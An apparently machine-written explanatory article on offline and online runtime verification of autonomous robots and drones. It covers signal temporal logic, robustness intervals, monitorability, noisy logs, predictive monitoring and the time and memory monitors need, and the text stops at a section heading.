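# Offline and Online Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Robots

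## What runtime monitoring is and how offline and online monitoring differ

Runtime monitoring, also called runtime verification, checks whether an actual run of a computer-controlled system meets its stated requirements. Engineers apply it to robots, drones, driverless vehicles and many other systems. As the system runs, it produces a *trace*, a time-ordered record of events or sensor values from that run. A *specification* is a requirement written in a formal language so that a program can check a trace against it. The *monitor* is the program, or occasionally the circuit, that does the checking. It outputs a *verdict*, which can be satisfied, violated, not yet known, or a number.

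An offline monitor checks the trace after the run, or the recorded part of it, is complete. An online monitor checks the trace as it grows, in the order events arrive, so its verdict, unlike an offline monitor's, can still change how the run ends.

In the research literature, engineers usually write only the specification, and a tool generates the monitor from it. Schirmer (2026), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a doctoral thesis on drones from the German Aerospace Center, concedes that this approach has not caught on widely in practice, partly because existing systems already contain monitoring code that adopters would have to extract and replace. The thesis also compares two versions of a monitor for the rule that after a command to climb, the altitude must rise over three consecutive readings within a second. The rule takes three lines in a specification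 language, while the handwritten version takes about forty lines of pseudocode and needs a separate timer thread, which can introduce timing bugs.

### Between testing and proof

Testing runs a system on scenarios chosen in advance. It takes little effort but leaves all other scenarios unexamined. In formal verification, engineers build a mathematical model M of the system and prove that every possible run σ of the model satisfies the specification φ, written ∀σ ∈ runs(M): σ ⊨ φ. Runtime monitoring also uses a formal specification, but it checks only whether a single actual run of the system satisfies it (σ ⊨ φ).

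Checking a single run is much easier than checking every possible run. Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, point out that checking one trace takes time polynomial in its length, whereas model checking (an automated search through all of a model's runs) is typically PSPACE-complete, which in practice makes it infeasible as the model grows. Monitoring also avoids the need to model unpredictable surroundings, such as a building full of people. However, a run that passes doesn't guarantee that the next one will. Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024), in *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, accept the same trade-off, getting precise information about the observed run but little about other possible runs.

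Monitoring and testing overlap, since a monitor can also compute the verdict for a test. Schirmer lists simulation and log analysis among the ordinary uses of monitors during development, before any monitor serves as a safety net in flight.

### A warehouse robot with two requirements

A robot that carries parcels across a warehouse where people also work might have a safety requirement to stay at least 0.5 m from people at all times and a performance requirement to complete each delivery within 60 s of the request. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a common language for requirements like these.

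An STL formula starts from predicates that compare a signal with a number, such as d ≥ 0.5, where d is the distance in meters to the nearest person. Formulas combine through *not*, *and*, *or* and *implies* (→), and through operators about time:

- □[a,b] φ, "always": φ holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now. Without the bounds, φ holds at every moment from now on.
- ◇[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ holds at some moment between a and b seconds from now.
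- φ U[a,b] ψ, "until": ψ comes true at some moment between a and b seconds from now, and φ holds up to that moment.

The robot's two requirements then become:

□ (d ≥ 0.5)

□ (request → ◇[0,60] delivered)

The second formula means that whenever a request comes in, a delivery follows within 60 s. Operators can also nest directly. Schirmer describes part of a drone's landing on a ship as ◇ □[0,5] p, where p is true when the drone is within 2 m of a point 20 m behind the ship. The drone has to reach that position at some moment and then hold it for five time steps.

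The delivery formula works only if the robot handles one order at a time. If two orders are open, delivering the first parcel would also satisfy the formula for the second, because the formula doesn't link each delivery to its own request. Schirmer handles this sort of problem with parameterized properties, which are templates from which the monitor starts a new copy, with its own clock, for each new item (waypoints in the thesis, orders here).

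Besides a yes or no, evaluating an STL formula on a trace can yield a number called *robustness*, the margin by which the trace satisfies the formula (positive) or violates it (negative). *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) sets out the usual rules for computing it. The robustness of a predicate is its signed distance from the threshold, so d ≥ 0.5 has robustness d − 0.5. *Not* flips the sign, *and* takes the smaller of two values, and *or* takes the larger. *Always* takes the minimum over its time window, and *eventually* takes the maximum.

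Suppose the robot measures d once a second and gets 2.1, 1.2, 0.62, 0.9 and 1.7 m. Subtracting 0.5 gives 1.6, 0.7, 0.12, 0.4 and 1.2. The minimum is 0.12, so the run satisfies the safety requirement with 12 cm to spare. If the third reading were 0.45 m instead, the robustness would be −0.05 and the verdict would be "violated".

That 12 cm may overstate the margin. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers three times the required distance between two such readings, so the true minimum may have been well under 0.62 m, and a reliable monitor would need far more frequent samples. For the delivery requirement, if *request* and *delivered* are yes-or-no signals, coded as +1 and −1, the formula's robustness is always +1 or −1, so a parcel that arrives one second late scores the same as one that never arrives. Engineers who want a margin in seconds can have the robot publish a timer w, the time since the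 open request, and require □ (w ≤ 60) instead. A run whose slowest delivery took 52 s then scores 8.

### From sensor health to mission goals

Both of these requirements concern the robot's whole job, but many useful monitors check something much smaller. Schirmer sorts monitoring properties into five levels. The lower three (item, system and aircraft) come from existing aviation standards. Schirmer added the upper two, mission and operation, reasoning that much of the safety argument for an autonomous aircraft depends on the limits of its mission and of the operation around it. The scheme also applies fairly easily to a warehouse.

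| Level | Schirmer's example for an aircraft | A warehouse counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item: one sensor or actuator | The laser scanner produces at least one valid measurement every second | The same rule for the robot's scanner |
| System: several items with one function | Acceleration summed over a second matches the change in velocity | Position from the wheels agrees with position from the scanner |
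| Aircraft: the whole vehicle | Within a second of a climb command, the altimeter shows a climb | Within a second of a stop command, the robot stands still |
| Mission: the current task | The aircraft reaches waypoint A, then B, then G | The robot completes each delivery within 60 s |
| Operation: limits on every task | When an emergency helicopter enters the airspace, the aircraft starts a safe landing within 30 s | The robot stays at least 0.5 m from people |

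The levels depend on one another. If the scanner has frozen, d is out of date, and a "satisfied" verdict on the 0.5 m rule means very little. Monitoring the bottom row therefore requires monitoring the top row too.

### Where the events come from

*Instrumentation* is the added code, wiring or message interception that supplies a monitor with events. Software instrumentation adds code to the robot's firmware, drivers or messaging layer. Hardware instrumentation adds wires that mirror a signal to the monitor. Schirmer's ideal case needs neither, because the signals already travel over a shared line, such as a CAN bus, where the monitor can read them. The thesis recommends taking only the signals that the specification needs.

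In one of their 20 guidelines, Caldas and colleagues advise developers to build in an interface for logging and filtering, since the people who later check the robot may have no access to its internals. They also warn that careless use of such an interface can slow the robot down, add noise to the data or open a security hole. A more basic limit is that the trace can be wrong. If the scanner reports 0.7 m while a person stands 0.4 m away, the trace satisfies the requirement even though the person is too close.

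Much of the work on robots uses ROS 2 (the Robot Operating System, version 2), software through which a robot's programs, or *nodes*, exchange messages. ROS 2's *Interfaces (topics, services, actions)* describes three kinds of channel. A *topic* is a one-way stream that some nodes publish to and any number of others subscribe to, which suits scanner readings. A *service* is a quick request and response, such as a query about the robot's configuration. An *action* is a long-running task with a goal, progress reports, a result and the option to cancel. Nav2, navigation software for ROS 2, uses actions extensively, and a delivery would naturally be one.

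Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) explain in *ROSMonitoring in Action* that ROS 2 builds each action from two topics and three services, although the programmer sees a single channel. A monitor that treats these as five unrelated channels cannot match progress reports to their goals. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's extension of the monitoring tool ROSMonitoring uses each goal's unique identifier to match acceptances, progress reports and results to that goal. For the warehouse robot, the identifier ties each delivery to its request even when two orders are open.

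The standard tool for saving a trace is ros2 bag, a command-line recorder. According to ROS 2's *Recording and playing back data*, it stores topics, services and actions in a database and can replay them, but it captures services and actions only if introspection is enabled for the relevant nodes. Service recording was added only in the Jazzy Jalisco release of 2024, according to *Jazzy Jalisco rosbag2 updates and new features*, a set of slides from ROSCon, the ROS developers' conference, so a log from an older robot may well contain every scanner reading but none of the requests that a delivery specification refers to.

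### A finished file or a growing one

For an offline monitor, the trace is a finished file. The monitor can read it several times, forward or backward, and jump to any position. To check a whole shift of deliveries, it could start from each delivery and search back for the request. An online monitor has only a prefix of the trace, the events up to now, and has to process them in the order they arrive. Twenty-five seconds after a request, with no delivery yet, the delivery requirement is neither satisfied nor violated, so the only correct verdict is "not yet known".

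Offline monitoring can take place before a robot is switched off. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) includes cases where the monitor receives the recording once enough events have accumulated. For example, a warehouse is monitoring offline if it uploads each robot's log every hour and checks the closed files while the robots keep driving.

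Events also do not always arrive in the order they happened. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues give the example of a drone with one node that publishes the battery charge and another that converts the charge into a status of healthy, warning, or critical (below 30%). Messages on a single topic generally arrive in sequence, but messages on different topics may not. The monitor may therefore receive "critical" before the reading that caused it and report a mismatch that never existed. To prevent this, they keep a buffer for each topic, wait until every buffer contains at least one message, and then release the message with the earliest timestamp. Buffering adds delay, and it can freeze the system if the monitor also blocks messages, since another node may need a held message before it can publish anything. An offline monitor avoids these problems by sorting the recorded file. The ROS 2 recorder,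 for instance, replays messages in the order of receipt by default, or in the order of sending on request.

A monitor can run online or offline whether it is on board the robot or on a separate computer, though people often confuse online monitoring with on-board monitoring. A monitor on the robot has access to internal data such as processor load, receives events quickly and shares the robot's clock. If the monitor is on a separate computer, it and the robot can each keep running when the other crashes, but the monitor has access to less data and the two clocks must be synchronized. For example, a warehouse server that checks live messages over the wireless network is doing online monitoring off the robot. A robot that checks its own log while it charges is doing offline monitoring on board.

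A separate choice is whether the robot waits for the monitor's verdict, as in synchronous monitoring, or carries on, as in asynchronous monitoring. Cassar and colleagues describe a spectrum between the two, using the rule that a user must log in before making a transaction. At the synchronous extreme, the whole system halts at every event until the monitor has checked it. In a milder version, only the component that produced the event halts. In a still milder one, that component halts only at transactions, since a login can't break the rule. At the asynchronous extreme, nothing halts. Events go into a buffer and the monitor works through them at its own pace, so the offending component may have moved on by the time the monitor finds a violation. This closely resembles offline monitoring, and some authors classify offline monitoring as a form of it. Cassar and colleagues keep them separate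 because an asynchronous monitor still runs alongside the system and extends its analysis event by event, whereas an offline monitor generally needs an existing recording.

Offline and online monitoring can be close in practice. In ROSMonitoring, a configuration file determines whether the tool logs the messages it intercepts for a later check or submits each one to a checking program during the run. Online, the monitor can publish a warning and let an offending message through, or it can hold the message back. Holding it back is a form of *enforcement*, which means blocking, changing or replacing a command because a monitor reported or predicted a violation.

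### The case for each mode

Cassar and colleagues stress that offline monitoring interferes with the robot during a run only through logging, and that some properties can be checked only by viewing the whole trace or passing through it backward. Because detection comes late, they recommend the method mainly for double-checking systems that people already trust. Schirmer adds that the analysis can be as computationally heavy as needed because no urgent decision depends on it. For example, a median over a long stretch of readings can require unbounded memory in a monitor running in flight, but is easy to compute from a log. Schirmer's thesis also presents offline algorithms that do more than report whether the specification was met. One finds which part of a landing violated the specification, and another computes the smallest change to the trace that would have satisfied it. Developers can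 also use the results as evidence when seeking certification.

The main argument for online monitoring is that it allows a system to respond to errors in time. Cassar and colleagues give the example of a power plant controller, where a late reaction can have serious consequences. In aviation, Schirmer links online monitors to run-time assurance, an architecture in which a monitor switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted fallback. Deshmukh and colleagues argue that online monitoring also saves memory and computing time. Embedded computers have little memory, so storing an entire trace for later is impractical, and a simulation that takes hours can stop at the first violation. They require an online algorithm to give estimates from partial signals, store very little and keep up with real time.

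Cassar and colleagues present offline monitoring as lighter because it avoids the work of checking during the run, while Deshmukh and colleagues present online monitoring as lighter because it avoids storing a full recording. Finding out which burden is greater on a particular robot requires measurement.

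## What theory says a monitor can conclude from a partial or a complete record

A monitor can't decide whether a property holds if the trace doesn't contain enough information, even with a faster computer or a bigger disk. Most of the theory about this limit assumes a system that runs indefinitely and a monitor that has received only the beginning of the run, but the results also apply to finished logs.

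### Good, bad and inconclusive prefixes

Let u be a prefix and φ a property. The standard approach considers every infinite sequence w that could follow u:

- If u followed by w satisfies φ for every w, then u is a *good* prefix and the verdict is "satisfied".
- If u followed by w violates φ for every w, then u is a *bad* prefix and the verdict is "violated".
- Otherwise the verdict is "not yet known".

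Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) work out this scheme in full in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* and check their theorems with a proof assistant. The verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are final because every extension of a good prefix is also good, and likewise for bad prefixes.

The bad prefixes of the warehouse robot's rule □ (d ≥ 0.5) are those that contain a reading below 0.5 m. The rule has no good prefixes, because however long the robot has kept its distance, it could still drive too close to someone later. On an unbounded run, a monitor can therefore refute the rule but never confirm it. Until a violation occurs, the correct verdict is "not yet known", and a green light on the operator's screen means only that no violation has occurred so far.

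The requirement ◇ delivered works the opposite way, because a monitor can confirm it permanently after one delivery but can't refute it however long it waits, since the parcel might still arrive. Theorists call properties like the 0.5 m rule *safety* properties, even when no one's safety is at stake, and properties like ◇ delivered *guarantee* properties.

A monitor can never reach a verdict on some requirements, even natural ones such as "every request is eventually granted", or □ (request → ◇ granted). Any prefix could continue with a grant for every request, which satisfies the property, or with a new request and no further grants, which violates it. No prefix is therefore good or bad, so the monitor would output "not yet known" forever.

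### Ugly prefixes and monitorability

A prefix is *ugly* if no finite extension of it is good or bad. Once a run has produced an ugly prefix, the monitor can never reach a conclusive verdict, so the engineer can switch it off. For the request-and-grant property, every prefix is ugly, including the empty one.

A property is *strongly monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes, so that a final verdict always remains possible. It is *weakly monitorable* if at least one prefix is good or bad. Consider the rule "if the robot starts in patrol mode, it must keep returning to its dock forever". The rule holds at once if the robot starts in any other mode, but no verdict can ever follow if it starts in patrol mode, so the rule is weakly but not strongly monitorable. Because a monitor outputs "not yet known" whether a verdict is still possible or not, *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman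 and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking whether a property is monitorable before building a monitor for it.

All safety and guarantee properties are strongly monitorable, and so is anything an engineer builds from finitely many of them with *and*, *or* and *not*. Weak monitorability is more fragile. Amjad and colleagues give a pair of properties that, translated to the warehouse, might read:

- The robot docks infinitely often, or its second event is a self-test.
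- The robot docks infinitely often, or its second event is not a self-test.

The second event of the run can confirm either rule on its own. Together, however, the two rules are equivalent to requiring that the robot dock infinitely often, which no prefix of the run can confirm or refute. An engineer who has checked that each rule is worth monitoring therefore can't assume that their conjunction is too.

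The word "strong" has no standard meaning. Grosen and colleagues use it as above, while Amjad and colleagues use it for a much smaller class, in which every run gets a verdict after finitely many events. The 0.5 m rule is outside that class because a run that never breaks the rule never gets a verdict.

### What a deadline changes

With a limit of 60 s, the delivery requirement becomes □ (request → ◇[0,60] delivered). A record in which a request goes more than 60 s without a delivery is now a bad prefix, so the monitor can refute the requirement. It still can't confirm the requirement over an unbounded run, but it can determine within about a minute of each request whether that request was met.

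To get a confirmation as well, the engineer has to put a time bound on the whole formula. The *horizon* of a specification is the length of future trace that is always enough to decide it. To calculate it, the engineer adds the upper bounds along each chain of nested operators and takes the largest sum. For an eight-hour shift, □[0,28800] (request → ◇[0,60] delivered) has a horizon of 28,860 s, so the monitor can give a definite yes or no one minute after the shift ends. A monitor can reach a verdict on any formula with a finite horizon, provided the trace covers the horizon and has no gaps.

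No event marks a missed deadline, so Grosen and colleagues define an observation as the events so far paired with the current time. In one example, event a must occur within 10 time units and event b must not occur within 20. After a at time 3 and an unrelated event at time 7, the verdict is "not yet known". If nothing else happens, the verdict at time 22 is "satisfied", purely because time has passed. An online monitor that runs only when a message arrives would miss this change, so it also needs a timer.

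The same paper makes "not yet known" more informative by adding two numbers, the shortest possible wait before "satisfied" and the shortest possible wait before "violated". For a single delivery request that has been open for 25 s, these are 0 s and 35 s, since the parcel could arrive immediately but the deadline is still 35 s away. If both numbers are infinite, no continuation can lead to a verdict, and the prefix is called ugly.

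Grosen and colleagues show that a program's ability to work out in advance whether a timed property is monitorable depends on how the engineer states the property. They use timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks that a transition can test and reset. Monitorability is decidable when the automaton is deterministic, meaning that each event at each moment allows only one move. The algorithm finds the states from which no continuation is acceptable, then works backward to find every state from which a run could reach them. It repeats this for the negated property, whose automaton has the same states and clocks but the opposite acceptance condition. A verdict is still possible exactly when the run's current state is in one of the two resulting sets.

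Strong monitorability is undecidable for nondeterministic timed Büchi automata. The proof shows that a program that could decide it could also determine whether such an automaton accepts every possible timed sequence, which was already known to be impossible. Even the verdict is uncomputable in general if the engineer supplies an automaton for the property but not for its negation. This is rarely a problem in practice, because people usually write a formula in a temporal logic such as MITL, which resembles STL but describes events. They can negate the formula and translate both versions into automata, so monitors for MITL are always possible. Grosen and colleagues leave open whether strong monitorability is decidable when both automata are available.

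### Robust satisfaction intervals

Three verdicts are coarse. A robot 0.6 m from a person and a robot 4 m away both get "not yet known". The robustness margin distinguishes them, but on a partial trace it isn't yet a single number. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore define the *robust satisfaction interval*, which runs from the lowest to the highest robustness that any completion of the trace could have:

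[ inf ρ(φ, x), sup ρ(φ, x) ], taken over all complete traces x that begin with the observed prefix.

To compute the interval, the monitor assigns an exact margin to each sample it has received and the full range the sensor allows to each sample still to come. It then applies the usual minimum and maximum rules separately to the lower and upper ends.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people for 10 s, or □[0,10] (d ≥ 0.5), and its sensor measures from 0 to 5 m once a second. A future sample can then have any margin from −0.5 to 4.5. The interval develops like this:

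| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Margin of this reading | Interval for the whole rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the start | – | – | [−0.5, 4.5] |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | [−0.5, 1.5] |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | [−0.5, 0.9] |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | [−0.5, 0.4] |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | [−0.5, −0.1] |

At 2 s the interval contains zero, so the outcome is open. At 3 s even the best possible continuation has a negative margin, so the violation is certain and an online monitor can report it 7 s before the window closes. If all the readings had stayed above 0.5 m, the monitor could not have confirmed satisfaction until the last sample at 10 s. The lower end of the interval would have remained at −0.5 until then, because any remaining sample might have been a collision.

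A rule is violated if the interval's upper end is negative and satisfied if its lower end is positive. If the interval includes zero, the verdict depends on the chosen policy. Under what Deshmukh and colleagues call the *weak* view, a rule counts as true until its violation is certain, while under the *strong* view it counts as false until its satisfaction is certain. At 2 s, the robot above passes on the weak view and fails on the strong one. Under a *neutral* view, the verdict depends on the samples so far or on a prediction of the rest.

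For some formulas, the step-by-step calculation gives a wider interval than the definition does, although Deshmukh and colleagues state that the two are identical. An example is "d is at least 0.5 or d is not at least 0.5" at a future moment. Every completion satisfies this formula with a margin of zero or more, but the calculation combines [−0.5, 4.5] with [−4.5, 0.5] and gets [−0.5, 4.5], which leaves the verdict open. Amjad and colleagues discuss the same effect for three-valued verdicts, where two parts of a formula can each be unknown although their disjunction is certain. Because the calculated interval may be too wide, a verdict may come late, but it won't be wrong.

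### What the interval hides after the first violation

Since each new sample can only rule out possibilities, the interval never widens. This helps until the first violation but is a drawback afterward. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* with a car that must stay below a speed of 10 for 100 time units. The car breaks the limit at time 20 and is 5 over it at time 30, when the upper end of the interval reaches −5, where it stays. The car slows to a legal speed at time 35 and speeds again between 40 and 45, but the monitor's output shows neither the recovery nor the new violation.

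The masking also occurs in offline monitoring, because it comes from the minimum in the definition of "always". An offline monitor that computes one robustness value for the whole recording also returns −5, but an analyst can run it again on the later part of the file. Some online monitors do something similar by resetting after each violation, which reveals the second violation but not the gradual recovery.

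Zhang and colleagues instead check at each instant whether the current reading is a cause of the violation. Their *Boolean causation monitor* collects the combinations of predicate and time that make the formula false. It flags the present instant if it appears in that collection. Otherwise, it marks the instant as irrelevant or, by a corresponding rule, as a cause of satisfaction. Suppose a car must start to decelerate within 5 time units whenever its speed exceeds 10, but its speed exceeds 10 from time 20 and it doesn't decelerate until time 30. A conventional monitor reports a violation at 25 and never changes its verdict. The causation monitor flags the instants from 25 and stops at 30, when the car slows down.

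A quantitative version reports the *violation causation distance*, which is how far the current reading is from being a cause. For the robot's 0.5 m rule it equals the current margin. If the run in the table above had continued, the two monitors would have reported:

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Upper end of interval | Violation causation distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
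| 4 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.45 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| 6 | 1.20 | −0.10 | 0.70 |

The last column shows a recovery at 4 s and a second, milder violation at 5 s. For a rule this simple, logging d − 0.5 would give the same column. The construction becomes useful for nested rules such as the braking example, where no single signal shows the margin. Zhang and colleagues prove that the upper end of the conventional interval is always the lowest violation causation distance so far, so anyone with the new output can reconstruct the old one.

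### When the log ends

The three-valued verdict depends only on the events, the time they cover and the specification, so it doesn't matter when the verdict is computed. An offline monitor that reads a log to the end reaches the same verdict as an online monitor that had received the same events by the time the log closed. Both verdicts are definite if the log covers the specification's horizon. If it stops earlier, both are open unless the recorded prefix is already good or bad, as it was once the robot in the table came within 0.4 m of someone.

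In the warehouse that uploads each robot's log every hour, suppose a request arrives 20 s before a file closes and the file contains no delivery. The offline monitor can report "not yet known", wait and join the file to the next one, or apply a *finite-trace* convention, which evaluates the formula as though nothing happened after the last event.

Amjad and colleagues describe one such convention, RV-LTL, which has four verdicts. It reports "satisfied" or "violated" when either is certain. Otherwise, it treats the trace as complete and reports "presumably satisfied" or "presumably violated". For the property "every request is eventually granted", a log with an open request at the end gets "presumably violated", and a log with none gets "presumably satisfied". This seems sensible, and it gives some output for a property that would otherwise get none.

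The convention can also give meaningless verdicts. Amjad and colleagues consider a light that flashes on and off forever and the property that it is on infinitely often. The presumptive verdict depends only on whether the light was on at the last observation. Similarly, for a robot that must keep returning to its dock, the verdict would depend on whether the robot was docked when the recording ended.

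Whether a monitor should treat a log as complete depends on why the log ended. If the robot finished its mission and shut down for good, the monitor can conclude that a parcel with no recorded delivery was never delivered. If the recorder merely started a new file or crashed, the monitor can't conclude this, because the robot may have delivered the parcel after the log ended. A log should therefore include the reason it stopped.

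The theory for online monitors is also weaker if a run can stop, because it normally assumes that another event will follow. Amjad and colleagues cite earlier work showing that if runs can be finite, only trivial properties, those that are always true or always false, get a verdict on every run.

### Missing, hidden and corrupted events

Logs have gaps in the middle too. Suppose that in the 10 s window the reading for 6 s is missing and the lowest of the others is 0.8 m. If the monitor treats the missing reading as unknown, the interval remains [−0.5, 0.3] and the verdict stays open even after the run ends. The algorithm of Deshmukh and colleagues treats a signal as holding its last value until the next sample, so it would fill the gap with the reading from 5 s and return exactly 0.3. An exact value from a log with gaps may depend on such an assumption, and engineers should know which one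 their tool uses.

Other events never enter the record because no sensor detects them. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, treats this as a question of what an observer can know. The observer knows that a fault has occurred if it occurred in every run of the system that is compatible with the observations. Bollig compares several small systems, which one can picture as robots that send a heartbeat at every step and may suffer a fault that is invisible in itself:

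- In one robot, the fault leads to permanent warnings two steps later. The observer learns of the fault almost at once.
- In another, the warnings come eventually, but after a delay of any length. The observer will learn of the fault, but nobody can say by when.
- In a third, the fault suppresses a single heartbeat. The observer can notice this only by keeping count of the steps, so a log that lists the messages without their times would lose the evidence.
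- In a fourth, the heartbeats continue as before. No recording of any length reveals the fault.

When a robot's warnings come late, a longer log helps, which favors offline analysis. An online monitor that has to stop the robot promptly can't rely on those warnings. When a robot's heartbeats never change, neither offline nor online monitoring helps, and the only remedy is another sensor.

Communication can also garble events that the robot did report. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) mention messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrived out of order and drones whose dropped telemetry caused spurious readings, so engineers had to tune the monitors by hand. Their logic covers four kinds of noise: lost events, events replaced by others, swaps of two neighboring events, and stuttering, where an event appears twice. It lets them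 state precisely which properties are immune to which noise, and when a verdict over a noisy channel is trustworthy.

In the warehouse example, whether a verdict can be trusted depends on both the rule and the fault in the channel. If the channel only loses messages, a received reading of 0.45 m still proves a violation of the 0.5 m rule, but a record with no violations proves little. Loss affects the delivery deadline more, because the absence of an event counts as evidence. A lost "delivered" message causes a false alarm, and a lost request hides a real failure. Swapped messages don't affect the 0.5 m rule, which ignores order, but they can place a delivery before its own request. Duplicates affect neither rule, though they would distort one that counts deliveries. If the channel can replace one event with another, no verdict on either rule can be trusted. Sorting the file by timestamp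 undoes the swaps, but lost or overwritten messages can't be recovered unless another copy exists.

### What a model of the robot adds

The theory so far allows for any continuation of the record, including physically impossible ones. Suppose a robot that can brake at 1 m/s² is approaching a person at 1.5 m/s. It needs 1.125 m to stop. If the person is standing still 1.4 m away, the robot will stop about 0.28 m from them even if it brakes immediately, so the violation is already inevitable. A monitor without a model still reports an interval of [−0.5, 0.9], because it allows for the robot stopping instantly. *Predictive monitoring* uses a model of the system to rule out such continuations, so it can reach a verdict earlier.

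*Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2022) uses equations of motion to determine whether a system can still satisfy a formula. Before the run, the algorithm works backward from the end and computes a *feasible set* for each time step, which contains the states from which some sequence of control inputs can still satisfy the rest of the formula. For an "always" requirement, a state is feasible if it is in the required region and one step can take the system into the next feasible set. For "eventually", a state is feasible if the robot is at the target and can still complete what follows, or if one step can take it into the next feasible set. During the run, the monitor only looks up whether the current state is in the set for that time step.

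In the paper's example, a robot must visit two regions to collect material and then be in an assembly region, with x from 7 to 9 and y from 1 to 3, during steps 8 to 10. It can move at most 0.9 in x and 0.8 in y per step, so at step 7 it must have x between 6.1 and 9.9 and y between 0.2 and 3.8. The robot is outside this area, so the monitor raises an alarm at step 7, before the robot has missed any part of the task. An alarm from this method means that no controller could rescue the task. The lack of an alarm means only that a successful course exists, and the robot may not take it. The method also handles only formulas without nested time operators and, for the most part, without overlapping time windows, so it cannot handle the delivery rule.

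*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) uses a model of the robot's decisions instead of its motion. The rover inspects a simulated nuclear waste store and must return to the entrance and abort the mission if it measures high radiation. The monitor considers only the continuations that the model permits. On a normal mission, it confirmed 8 events before the end that the rover would visit all the waypoints. After a dangerous reading, it concluded that the mission could no longer succeed, 2 events before the rover announced the abort. It could not confirm the successful completion of a normal mission early, because that depends on the final event.

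A model can make an otherwise unmonitorable property monitorable. One of the rover's requirements is that a dangerous reading is eventually followed by an abort, with no deadline. This has the same form as "every request is eventually granted", which gets no verdict without a model. With the model, the monitor confirmed the requirement one event before the abort, because every continuation the model permitted contained an abort. A model can also let a monitor confirm safety properties. In one of Bollig's examples, every run contains exactly one special event, either an error or a harmless signal. Once the harmless signal has occurred, the monitor can conclude that no error will occur.

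All these verdicts depend on the model's accuracy. If the robot's brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the monitor will miss violations that are already inevitable, and if they are stronger, it will raise false alarms. The same two errors arise when the model is right but the feasible sets are too hard to compute exactly. Yu and colleagues note that overly large sets lead to missed alarms and overly small ones to false alarms, and they recommend the smaller sets for safety-critical systems.

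Ferrando and colleagues add a separate verdict, "reject", for a trace that the model doesn't permit, such as one where the rover drives on to another waypoint after a dangerous reading. "Reject" means that the model no longer supports the monitor's predictions, not that the rover has violated the requirement. A prediction can therefore be withdrawn later in the run, unlike the final verdicts of a monitor without a model. If the monitor has confirmed that an abort will follow and the rover then drives on, the output changes from "satisfied" to "reject". The check works only when the departure from the model appears in the events. Worn brakes or a miscalibrated radiation sensor can produce a sequence of events that the model permits, and Ferrando and colleagues don't claim to predict such failures.

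## How monitors compute their verdicts, and the time and memory they need

Offline and online monitors reach the same verdict on the same events, but they differ in how much of the trace they can read at once. This difference determines which algorithms they can use and how much time and memory those algorithms need.

### Working up the formula tree

To check an STL formula on a finished trace, a monitor first parses the formula into a tree. The leaves are predicates such as d ≥ 0.5, and every node above them is a single operator. The monitor computes the margin of each leaf at every moment of the trace. It then moves up the tree, applying each operator to the series from the nodes directly below it to produce a new series. The robustness of the whole run is the first value in the series at the root.

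Take the formula ◇[0,2] □[0,2] p, which requires that at some moment in the next 2 s, p starts to hold for 2 s. Suppose the margins of p, sampled once a second, are 4, 2, 5, 1 and 3:

| Time (s) | Margin of p | □[0,2] p | ◇[0,2] □[0,2] p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 1 | – | – |
| 4 | 3 | – | – |

Starting from each moment in turn, "always" takes the minimum of three margins. "Eventually" then takes the maximum of the three results. The dashes mark moments whose window runs past the end of the trace.

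With a complete trace, the monitor can also fill in the series for "until" backward from the last sample. If the "until" has no time limit, the value of φ U ψ at any moment is max(ψ now, min(φ now, the value of φ U ψ one step later)), so the monitor needs to carry only one number from step to step. A monitor that reads forward can't do this, because it doesn't yet have the value one step later.

The drawback of the offline method is the storage it needs. An eight-hour shift at ten samples a second produces 288,000 samples, or about 2.3 MB for each series at eight bytes per number, which is more than many embedded controllers have available.

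### The horizon sets the delay and the buffer

Deshmukh and colleagues' online monitor keeps the tree in memory and gives each node a queue of only those results that a node higher up may still use. When a new sample arrives, the monitor changes only the entries that depend on it. Rerunning the offline algorithm from the start at every new sample would also produce an online monitor, but the work per sample would grow throughout the run.

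The horizon tells the monitor which results those are. Consider a rule about stopping:

□[0,30] (stop → ◇[2,10] □[0,5] still)

For the next 30 s, whenever a stop command arrives, the robot must begin, between 2 and 10 s later, to stand still for 5 s. To find out when each part matters, the algorithm starts at the top and adds each time operator's interval on the way down:

| Part of the formula | Times at which the monitor needs its value (s) |
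| --- | --- |
| The whole formula | 0 |
| stop → ◇[2,10] □[0,5] still | 0 to 30 |
| stop | 0 to 30 |
| ◇[2,10] □[0,5] still | 0 to 30 |
| □[0,5] still | 2 to 40 |
| still | 2 to 45 |

The horizon is therefore 30 + 10 + 5 = 45 s. The monitor can ignore *still* during the first 2 s and *stop* after 30 s. At ten samples a second, it needs at most 431 values of *still*.

Many online monitors evaluate a formula for every moment of the run, not just time 0. The queues then also have to align results that become available at different times. The monitor can't determine whether the robot stood still in time after a stop command until 15 s have passed, so it has to store each value of *stop* for 15 s before combining it with that result.

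### A sliding minimum in one pass

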